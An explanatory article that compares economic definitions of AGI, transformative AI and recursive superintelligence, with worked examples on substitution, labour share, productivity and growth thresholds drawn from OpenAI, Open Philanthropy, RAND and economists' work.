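# Three definitions of advanced AI: work-replacing AGI, transformative AI and recursive superintelligence

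## What a definition of advanced AI fixes, and the economics needed to compare definitions

People often use the terms artificial general intelligence, transformative AI and superintelligence interchangeably for AI advanced enough to matter to whole economies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in its economic sense, is AI that can do most or all economically valuable human work at least as well as people. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Recursive superintelligence is superintelligence that arrives through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Some researchers expect superintelligence to arrive this way.

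The choice among these terms affects forecasts and policy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to different definitions of AGI. They don't attribute all of it to definitions, because forecasters with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. In 2024 war games, players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

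### One system, three verdicts

Suppose a laboratory has built an AI that can do any office job a person can do remotely, including bookkeeping, contract drafting, programming and AI research. Only the laboratory's own staff can use it.

This system probably counts as AGI, though one could still argue about nursing, plumbing and other physical work, since a definition that covers "most" valuable work doesn't settle whether office work is enough. It is clearly not TAI, because wages, output and employment outside the laboratory have not changed. Even if every economist agreed that releasing the system would transform the economy, it has not done so yet.

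Whether the model leads to recursive superintelligence depends on what the laboratory does with it. Using it to process invoices would not start a recursive process. Recursive self-improvement begins if the staff set thousands of copies to work on AI research, and the resulting model takes over that research and does it better. Recursive superintelligence would be reached only when a later model in this process greatly exceeds people.

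Conversely, AI that falls short of AGI could change the economy a great deal simply by becoming cheap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives an example. If the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Today's AI abilities would then become a commodity, with wide effects on jobs and industry, even if the best models stopped improving. It is unclear whether those effects would match the Industrial Revolution's, but the definition of TAI doesn't rule out AI having effects on that scale without being AGI.

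### Ability, effect and process

AGI is defined by an ability, TAI by an effect, and recursive superintelligence by a process and its result, so each requires different evidence. Researchers can try to test for an ability before anyone uses the system. They have to wait for an effect to occur and then show that AI caused it. Evidence of the process is found inside the laboratories, in who or what does the research and whether each round produces a better researcher.

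Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in a draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, similarly say that TAI concerns outcomes, while AGI concerns the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, question treating AGI as simply an ability. They argue that whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on laws, organisations and complementary inventions as much as on the AI. For example, they say no AI can fully do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, because society will not let an AI run large experiments on people at its own discretion. They therefore consider it a category error to try to settle the question with a laboratory test.

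This is a good objection to any definition that requires AI to actually outperform people in their jobs. It is weaker against a definition that asks whether the AI would do the work as well as a person with the same access and authority. That question is about the system itself, but it is hard to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can imitate a real workplace convincingly enough to test it, and Sarma and colleagues also think broad real-world abilities may be hard to verify in the laboratory.

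A second weakness of ability definitions is that the list of human tasks changes. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, yet nobody considers those machines AGI. When machines make a task cheap, people move to other tasks. A threshold such as "80% of human work" therefore needs to specify the date of the work it refers to.

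Genewein and colleagues treat AGI and superintelligence as levels of ability, and recursive improvement as only one of four routes between them. The other routes are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of AI agents that together achieve more than any member could alone. Several routes may operate at once, so superintelligence could arrive with little recursive improvement. Recursive improvement could also begin and then stall, because experiments, training runs and new chips still take time and money even when AI does all the thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that AGI could exist while recursive self-improvement is still far off, "or vice versa."

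### RAND's three stages

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts tend to run together:

- **Capability exists.** An AI system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Capability is deployed.** Widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability, but broad social effects have yet to appear.
- **Society changes.** AI begins to have a measurable and significant effect on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

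An AI that can do office work but remains in the laboratory has reached only the stage of existence. AI researchers usually forecast when that stage will arrive, while economists usually forecast social change, so one expert can predict "AGI by 2030", another "no major labor impact until 2045", and both can be right.

A gap of fifteen years is short compared with electricity's. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, since firms must build products, retrain staff and reorganise, and legislators must adapt the rules. But AI could spread faster because software needs no new wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gap by helping with its own deployment.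 Still, fast adoption of a chatbot is weak evidence about how fast firms will reorganise around one, and reorganisation is what took decades with electricity.

The stages also matter for when governments should act. A dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely available, so governments have to time safety measures by what AI systems can do. For labour and education policy, they can wait for signs in the economy, which come later and give more time to adjust. Recursive self-improvement is hard to place in this sequence because a laboratory could go through many rounds of it before deploying anything, so outsiders tracking wages would not see its effects until late.

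### Production, substitution and the labour share

Predicting wages or growth from a definition of advanced AI requires some economics. A *production function* gives the amount of output produced from given amounts of inputs. Its simplest form, written Y = F(K, L), relates output (Y) to two inputs, capital (K), which includes machines, buildings and software, and labour (L).

In an economy where output is the square root of the product of machines and workers, 100 machines and 100 workers produce 100 units. Doubling both inputs doubles output to 200, a property called constant returns to scale. With the same 100 workers, the economy needs 400 machines to produce 200 units, because each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

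How much the extra machines help depends on how well they can stand in for workers, which the *elasticity of substitution* measures. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 2%, the elasticity is 2. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of economic models of advanced AI, uses left and right shoes as an example of zero elasticity. However cheap left shoes become, nobody buys more of them than right shoes. At the other extreme are perfect substitutes, where buyers take whichever is cheaper. Inputs are called gross substitutes if their elasticity is above one and gross complements if it is below one.

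The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to workers. In the example economy, if firms compete for workers and pay each one what an additional worker would add to output, each of the 100 workers earns 0.50 and the labour share is 50%. The table shows what happens when the number of machines rises from 100 to 400 while the number of workers stays the same. It uses the standard formula for a constant elasticity ε, Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ) with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, which becomes the square-root rule when ε is one.

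| Elasticity of substitution | Output (was 100) | Labour share (was 50%) | Pay per worker (was 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 80% | 1.28 |
| 1 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 225 | 33% | 0.75 |
| Infinite | 250 | 20% | 0.50 |

Output rises most in the case where workers gain least. The labour share and pay can also move in opposite directions. With an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls, but output grows so much that workers' pay rises by 50%. With an elasticity of 0.5, labour becomes a *bottleneck*, an input that limits total output because machines cannot replace it. Output in this economy never passes 200, however many machines it adds.

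Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a shorter reworking of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one. AI that meets an ability definition can do a worker's whole job, so it makes capital a better substitute for labour. This raises the elasticity and moves the economy down the table.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series defines the labour share as labour compensation divided by the current-dollar value of output. The bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low for the United States, with workers receiving about $53 of every $100 of output. This is notable because growth theory has long treated the share as roughly constant. It does not show that AI is the cause, since the share was already drifting down in the decades before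 current AI.

### Total factor productivity

An economy can also produce more from the same inputs. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1%, so combined input, weighted by their shares of cost, grew 1.7%. TFP growth is output growth minus combined input growth, which was 0.8% (the published figures are rounded). It has averaged 0.9% a year since 1987.

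TFP is a residual, so it picks up new technology but also better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between industries. A rise in TFP is not by itself evidence of AI's effect. AI can also raise output without raising TFP, because the bureau counts computers, software and research spending as capital. A boom in AI investment raises measured inputs along with output, and TFP rises only if output grows by more than the added inputs can account for.

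### Three kinds of growth

"AI will raise growth" can mean at least three things. Suppose an economy has been growing 2% a year. AI might raise its output by 10% once, after which growth returns to 2%. It might raise the growth rate to 4% permanently. Or it might make the growth rate keep rising, from 2% in the first year to 3% in the second, and by another percentage point every year after that.

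| | Output after 10 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change (2% a year) | 122 | 181 |
| One-time rise of 10% | 134 | 199 |
| Growth of 4% a year | 148 | 324 |
| Growth rate rising one point a year | 187 | about 9,000 |

These paths are easy to tell apart after thirty years but easy to confuse early on, especially because a one-time rise seldom happens all at once. If the 10% rise were spread over ten years, it would add about one percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. For most of the decade, it would look like a permanently higher growth rate.

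The Industrial Revolution is the standard example of a rise in the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe it as raising world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. That rate is modest in any single year, but it changed the world because it continued for so long.

*Explosive growth*, in the strict sense, is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Some authors use the phrase for any very high rate. One proposed marker of TAI is output growth of at least 30% a year, but an economy growing at a steady 30% is not explosive in the strict sense. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. That is extremely fast, but it is exponential rather than explosive as long as the multiple stays at ten.

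A growth rate can also rise so quickly that, in theory, output becomes infinite by a fixed date. Suppose technology's growth rate doubles whenever its level doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so any number of doublings fits within two years. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it is the origin of the word "singularity" in discussions of AI. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out both infinite output and unending exponential growth. They take seriously the possibility that growth follows a hyperbolic curve for a while, until a scarce resource such as land or energy slows it. Genewein and colleagues expect AI research done by AI to slow in a similar way, but say that nobody yet knows at what point.

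## AGI defined as AI that can replace human work

The best-known definition of AGI as a substitute for human workers comes from OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Whether the promise applies therefore depends on how one interprets the definition of AGI.

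OpenAI's other texts do little to clarify how to read its definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which refers to general ability and doesn't mention work. In *Our principles* (April 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

### The Charter's definition, phrase by phrase

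**"Highly autonomous"** excludes ordinary tools. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that Google's search engine has recalled facts better than any person for at least a decade, and that Excel can work through complex financial equations instantly. Neither does anything until somebody makes a request. But OpenAI sets no minimum degree of autonomy. One AI might draft contracts alone for a week while another needs a lawyer's approval every ten minutes, and it is unclear whether the second counts as highly autonomous.

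The plural **"systems"** leaves unclear whether one system must do most work or whether thousands of specialised programs could do it between them, with one preparing tax returns and another reading X-rays. Such a collection could beat people at most work even if none of its programs were general. The word "general" in AGI suggests that OpenAI didn't mean such a collection, but the definition doesn't exclude it.

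"Outperform" means doing better, so an AI that keeps accounts exactly as well as a bookkeeper, at a hundredth of the cost, might not qualify. Sarma and colleagues avoid this result by requiring work "at or above human level". OpenAI's wording also covers an AI that beats bookkeepers but needs computing worth ten times their salary, even though no firm would replace anyone with it. High-level machine intelligence, a term used in expert surveys, requires machines to be both better and cheaper than workers.

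**"Humans"** could mean the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person or the average of everyone, as Fletcher and Khan note. The choice matters most for skilled work. Few people can read a chest X-ray, so an AI could beat the average adult at it and still be worse than every radiologist. For paid work, the natural comparison is someone who does the job for a living, though that could be anyone from a trainee to the head of department. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, also considers the conditions of the comparison, such as how much access and effort each side gets. For example, a lawyer with a legal database and a week to prepare is much harder to match than the same lawyer in an exam room.

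**"Most"** presumably means more than half, but it could be more than half of tasks, hours or wages. Counting tasks is the least reliable, because "doing the accounts" can be one task or forty. Counting hours avoids that problem but gives a surgeon's hour the same weight as a cleaner's, while counting wages gives the surgeon's hour more. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann uses wages in what Mann calls the Economic Turing Test. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI passes for a given job if it does the work and an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann's threshold is 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. Mann offers this as a test for transformative AI, but it is closer to a definition of AGI, because it measures whether AI can do people's jobs, and an AI could pass it before the economy had changed much.

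"Economically valuable work" includes physical work on a plain reading, since people pay for plumbing and nursing. Google limits its definition to "most cognitive tasks". Unpaid work is another difficulty. Cooking and looking after children at home take many hours but earn no wages, so they are a large share of work measured in hours but none of it measured in wages.

The definition also doesn't specify whether AI must be able to outperform people or must already be doing so in real jobs. AGI would arrive earlier under the first reading than under the second, or at the same time.

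### Stricter and looser versions

Defining AGI by its ability to replace human work predates OpenAI. Gubrud (1997), writing about arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used the term for AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. Gubrud's examples include running a mine or factory, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. The AI needn't be conscious or built like a brain, as long as it can replace brains in such tasks. "Essentially any" is a much stricter requirement than the "most" in OpenAI's definition, but Gubrud's definition covers only mental work, so the AI would have to be able to replace a mine's manager but not its miners.

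A more recent version is the "drop-in remote worker", a phrase Leopold Aschenbrenner used in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take it to mean an AI that can do everything a remote worker can, which would automate all cognitive tasks. "Drop-in" adds the condition that a firm could give the AI a login and a manager without redesigning the job around it. If AI worked like this, firms could skip much of the kind of reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity.

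Readers have differed on how broad Aschenbrenner's standard is. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, a forum post, describes millions of drop-in remote workers. Another post, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, defines AGI as a drop-in replacement for a remote machine-learning researcher or engineer. The second standard covers one small profession, so an AI could meet it, and perhaps start improving itself, while doing a tiny fraction of the economy's work.

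METR, which tests what AI systems can do, adds a condition about time. Its *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. An AI that beats experts at every hour-long task might still not qualify, because long projects require remembering earlier decisions and noticing when a plan has stopped working.

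The highest standard of skill is "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt introduced the term in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues adopted it for their forecasts. TED-AI must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills, but it doesn't need to perform physical tasks.

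The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), estimated that AI could perform 80% of the work in 80% of all jobs over the next 25 years. He included farm workers, doctors, salespeople and engineers. This was a forecast, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat it as a working definition of advanced AI. If all jobs involve the same amount of work, AI that met this definition could do 64% of all work, plus whatever it can do in the remaining jobs. But it might not be able to take over any job completely, since people might still have to do at least a fifth of the work in each.

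Khosla's target has changed since then. A slide in Khosla Ventures' *AI Dystopia or Utopia* (2025) gives a date before 2030 for AI that could do "80% of 80% of all non-labor", with doctors, accountants and structural engineers among the examples. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Khosla predicted that from about 2030 AI would be capable of doing "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs". The two figures are consistent only if Khosla was again multiplying 80% by 80%, which gives 64%. The forecast in the interview appears to be almost twenty years earlier than the one in the 2024 essay, though some of the difference may come from dropping farm work and other physical labour, which makes the target easier to meet.

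### One AI, six verdicts

Consider an economy with 100 workers who all work the same hours. Forty do cognitive work that they could do remotely, and earn $90,000 a year each. Sixty do physical work and earn $40,000 each. Total wages are $6 million, of which 60% goes to cognitive work and 40% to physical work.

Suppose a company builds an AI that is better than the typical professional at every cognitive job but worse than the best professionals. It can't do any physical work. The table applies six versions of the definition to this AI.

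| Version | What the AI can do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most work, counted by wages | 60% | Passes |
| Most work, counted by hours | 40% | Fails |
| Drop-in remote worker | All remote work | Passes |
| TED-AI | Less than the best professionals | Fails |
| 80% of the work in 80% of all jobs | All the work in 40% of jobs | Fails |
| 80% of the work in 80% of non-physical jobs | All the work in all of them | Passes |

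The first two rows are both fair readings of OpenAI's definition. To meet the definition by hours as well as by pay, the AI would need to do more than ten of the sixty physical jobs, which would require capable robots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect robotics to lag behind cognitive AI. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the progress of both technologies and still give different dates for AGI if one measures work by pay and the other by hours.

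Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the drop-in remote worker a more demanding standard than Khosla's. That is true within office work, where a drop-in remote worker must do all the tasks and Khosla's standard requires only 80% of them. Across the whole economy, an AI can meet either standard without meeting the other. The AI in the table is a drop-in remote worker but fails Khosla's original test. An AI that could do 80% of the tasks in every job, including physical ones, would pass Khosla's test and most readings of OpenAI's, but it couldn't fully replace any of the 100 workers.

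A firm with the first AI could close its accounts department, while a firm with the second would still need accountants, though perhaps fewer, and would have to work out how to divide each job between person and machine.

### The share of human work is a moving target

Wages are an unstable measure because AI can change them. Suppose competition from the AI in the example halves cognitive workers' pay to $45,000, while everyone keeps the same hours and physical workers' pay stays the same. Cognitive work then earns $1.8 million of the $4.2 million in total wages, or 43%. The AI can do the same work as before, but it no longer does most work as measured by wages. To avoid this, a definition would have to use the wages people earned before the AI arrived.

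Counting tasks has a similar weakness, because the share of human tasks that machines can do changes as the economy responds to the machines. Economists call such a share endogenous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate this with the work people did in 1800, most of which machines have since taken over.

Suppose people do 100 tasks and AI learns to do 80 of them more cheaply. Workers concentrate on the other 20 and take up 80 new ones that AI can't yet do. AI can then do 80% of the original tasks but none of the tasks people now do. If this happened again every thirty years, AI could take over most human work many times without ever reaching a threshold for AGI that was continually updated to reflect the work people currently do.

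Fixing the list of tasks at a certain date solves part of the problem. "80% of the work people did in 2018" is a definite target, and a reasonable one for a forecast that covers a decade or two. Over a longer period, such a target becomes too easy. Tractors, looms and washing machines, which have no intelligence, can together do most of the work people did in 1800.

The objection is much weaker against definitions that require AI to do nearly everything. Gubrud's AI has to do whatever still needs human thought, and a drop-in remote worker has to do whatever remote workers do that year, including tasks that nobody has invented yet. TED-AI's condition about learning new skills is important for the same reason. When looms took over weaving, weavers could move to other work because looms couldn't learn it. If AI learns new cognitive work as well as the best people do, displaced office workers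 can't count on finding other cognitive work that AI can't do. This ability to learn new work has no precedent since 1800, and it is very different from being able to do a high percentage of today's tasks.

### Definitions that measure the mind

Some researchers compare AI with a human mind instead of a worker. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues explain that Hendrycks's team divides intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychologists' tests to produce a single score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI" rate how well a system performs and how broad its abilities are. METR describes five levels, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people at non-physical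 tasks, to "Superhuman", which beats every skilled person. DeepMind's researchers put the chatbots of 2023 at the first level. None of these results measures what share of paid work AI could do. An AI with poor long-term memory might still do a job if the firm gave it searchable notes, and an AI with a perfect score could cost too much to employ. Aguilera Briones applied several definitions to the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim failed under Hendrycks's definition, and it could not be judged under work-based definitions without evidence that AI was substituting for labour.

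### How much work AI can do and how much it has replaced

Evidence about ability is easier to find than evidence about replacement. METR measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and estimates the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this was nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. That result was above an already exponential trend, so it is best to treat five hours as a minimum for the models of late 2026. However, the tasks come mainly from software work, and a 50% success rate would be unacceptable in an employee. METR's definition of AGI also requires projects that last months. A working month is about 160 hours, which is five doublings from five hours.

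AI may already meet a high standard in programming. Fletcher and Khan cite Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who compares Claude's coding ability with that of the company's top software engineers. Amodei has a commercial interest in the comparison, but as an employer of software engineers, she is also well placed to make it. Even if the comparison is entirely right, it covers only one of the skills used in one well-paid occupation.

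For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who estimated GPT-4's effect on more than 18,000 tasks. It would significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19% of American jobs and at least 10% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Khosla's threshold requires AI to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, so GPT-4 was far from meeting it, even on the generous assumption that AI can do every task it affects. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the study is more useful as a starting point than as a measure of AI today.

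The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is a small, well-documented case of AI taking over paid work. Between October and December 2025, AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its text from the lead researcher's outlines. The four human authors chose the direction, judged which material mattered and checked every reference. They found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that did not exist, and sent drafts back to the models dozens of times. AI did most of the work if measured by words written, but the project still needed four researchers. They say AI helped a small team produce a fuller review more quickly, and they expect AI agents to take over much of the coordination that people did by hand.

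National statistics don't measure replacement of this kind, because a researcher who checks an AI's draft is still counted as a researcher. The record-low American labour share is weak evidence of it, since the decline began before current AI. Employment is an even less reliable guide, because people who lose tasks to machines can move into other jobs. AI could therefore replace a large part of today's work without causing a lasting rise in unemployment.

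## Transformative AI, defined by its effect on the economy and society

The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. It judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) therefore asked whether AI could compare with what he took to be the most significant developments in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He called AI transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either revolution.

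This leaves a great deal to judgement, as Karnofsky admitted, so he added a more detailed definition. Under this one, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, without their help, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
- It could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, without help and for roughly what it costs to employ people.
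- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

An AI that designed a cheap new source of energy would fit the first description, provided the energy changed the world. The third might cover an AI that let a government monitor every phone call and camera feed in a country, which could change how people live without raising economic output. Karnofsky wasn't sure whether that surveillance would count, and thought it would depend on how events played out.

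The rough definition depends on the effect AI has, but an AI fits the second description as soon as it could do the work, even if nobody uses it. For example, an AI that can do remote office work but is used only by its own laboratory isn't transformative under the rough definition. It could be under the detailed one, if it is cheap enough to run and if remote office work earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one.

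The second description also avoids two weaknesses of OpenAI's definition of AGI. It specifies the date of the work, so the target doesn't move when people change jobs, and it excludes an AI that costs far more than the workers it could replace.

### Why the term doesn't require human-like ability

The other terms used in 2016, including AGI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, were all defined by comparing AI with people. Karnofsky meant TAI to be a mostly looser term than these. An AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up research as much as the Scientific Revolution did, yet be unable to manage a shop or comfort a patient. Whether it was conscious or had emotions would not affect whether it counted as TAI.

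He wanted to include such cases for two reasons. First, their benefits and dangers could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. Second, they affected his view of when TAI might arrive. If many paths lead to TAI, and most don't require AI to reproduce everything a human brain does, then TAI is more likely to arrive within a given period than AI that matches human abilities in every area.

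The definition's main weakness is its almost total reliance on a historical comparison, because readers have their own ideas of how big the Industrial Revolution was. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who met the definition misunderstood it. Business writers had been promoting a "4th industrial revolution", usually meaning something much smaller. To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the first Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the two world wars or the second and third industrial revolutions. On this scale, AI that mattered as much as electricity or computers would fall well short of transformative.

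Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, respond to the same confusion by splitting the term into three levels.

| Level | What AI could change | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity |
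| Radically transformative | The same, by enough to alter measures of human progress radically | Agricultural and industrial revolutions |

At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Abandoning electricity now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. Nuclear weapons affected far fewer parts of life, but they permanently changed how great powers think about fighting each other.

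This scheme is clearer than the single term, but it changes what "transformative" means. Karnofsky's transformative AI is "radically transformative" here, and plain "transformative" now means something like electricity. Other work mixes the two meanings. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* takes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks, but defines TAI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, a standard that electricity also meets.

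The levels needn't arrive in order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radical change could come without any smaller transformation as a warning. They also point out that the Industrial Revolution seems to have needed a cluster of technologies, and that no single invention is known to have caused it. AI alone might still cause radical change, since it is less a single technology than a method that yields many, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

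### Growth rates as a threshold

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a widely used forecast of TAI for Open Philanthropy, makes "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" easier to check by defining it as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra explains that growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 1% after it, so TAI should be able to multiply growth by ten again. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so the threshold is about 30%. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) gives Cotra's range as 20–30% and uses 30% as the threshold for explosive growth.

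The tenfold standard depends on comparing growth rates by ratio. On Cotra's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised annual growth from 0.1% to 1%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. The same increase today would raise growth from 3% to only 3.9%, and Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy counts even 4% growth as part of the "standard story", in which nothing dramatic happens. The ratio is the better measure if what matters is how quickly life changes, because an economy takes about 700 years to double at 0.1% a year and 70 years at 1%.

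Another tenfold shortening would be easy to notice. Davidson notes that Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity to their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 at about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years.

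Economists have proposed a much lower threshold, based on total factor productivity (TFP). In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) define TAI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. They suggest that AI could do this by enabling new goods or production processes, making cognitive labour abundant, or creating new kinds of organisation (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They seem to have added the number late. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues preferred to track many indicators together and doubted that any one would show a sharp boundary.

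TFP growth must be converted into output growth before it can be compared with Davidson's 30%. American TFP has grown by 0.9% a year since 1987, so the TFP threshold is between 2.7% and 4.5% a year. If labour and capital kept adding 1.7 percentage points a year, as they did in 2025, output would grow by 4.4% to 6.2% a year.

Growth would then rise further, because firms would invest part of the extra output in more machines. The growth of labour-augmenting technology, which has the same effect on output as adding workers, gives a rough long-run figure. Trammell and Korinek estimate that this technology has improved by about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. In the standard growth model, output per worker eventually grows at this rate. As long as the labour share stays constant, tripling TFP growth triples the rate. With a constant number of workers, the economists'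 threshold therefore corresponds to output growth of 6% to 10% a year.

| Threshold | Growth a year | Doubling time | Output after 10 years (from 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (world economy today) | 3% | 23.4 years | 134 |
| Three times average TFP growth, at first | 4.4% | 16.1 years | 154 |
| Five times average TFP growth, at first | 6.2% | 11.5 years | 182 |
| Three times average TFP growth, long run | 6% | 11.9 years | 179 |
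| Five times average TFP growth, long run | 10% | 7.3 years | 259 |
| Low end of Cotra's range | 20% | 3.8 years | 619 |
| Davidson's 30% | 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Suppose AI makes the American economy grow by 8% a year throughout the 2030s, so that output more than doubles in the decade. By the economists' measure, TAI has probably arrived, but growth is only about a quarter of the rate Davidson's definition requires. Davidson's threshold also applies to the whole world, whereas a single country could reach a TFP threshold on its own.

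Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. They set no numerical threshold. Their definition depends on whether adding machines alone can keep output growing, or whether a shortage of workers eventually stops it. This is a condition on how the economy works, rather than on what the AI can do or what has happened to output. They then use an economic model to derive fast growth from this condition.

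### The label drifts back towards replacing workers

Several authors now use "transformative AI" for something close to AGI. Fletcher and Khan report that one of them, Ben Mann, prefers the term to "AGI". But Mann's hiring test, which sets a threshold of 50% of jobs weighted by pay, closely resembles the second of Karnofsky's three descriptions and omits the other two, which concern science and surveillance.

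*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) goes further, defining TAI as AI that lets unaided machines do "every economically valuable task better than humans". Such AI could fully automate labour "if implemented", meaning if firms and governments chose to use it. The paper's next sentence quotes Karnofsky's rough definition as though it described the same thing. "Every" is much stricter than the "most" in OpenAI's definition of AGI, and "if implemented" means that the definition depends on what AI is able to do, whether or not it is used.

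As a result, TAI has gone from being easier to reach than AGI to being harder. Under Karnofsky's definition, an AI could be TAI without being AGI. Growiec and colleagues cite evidence that today's models already count as AGI, but they treat TAI as still to come. Readers who see the claim that "AGI is here but TAI is not" therefore need to know which definition of TAI it uses.

Economists who study TAI have also described it by ability. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who elsewhere define TAI by TFP growth, organised a National Bureau of Economic Research conference on it in 2025 and asked speakers to assume that the technology already existed. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, they recall offering speakers Dario Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI systems that match or beat the brightest people in virtually every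 cognitive domain, each working 10 to 100 times faster. Such AI is closer to superintelligence than to Mann's new hire.

Karnofsky's own usage also narrowed, but in a different direction. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology.

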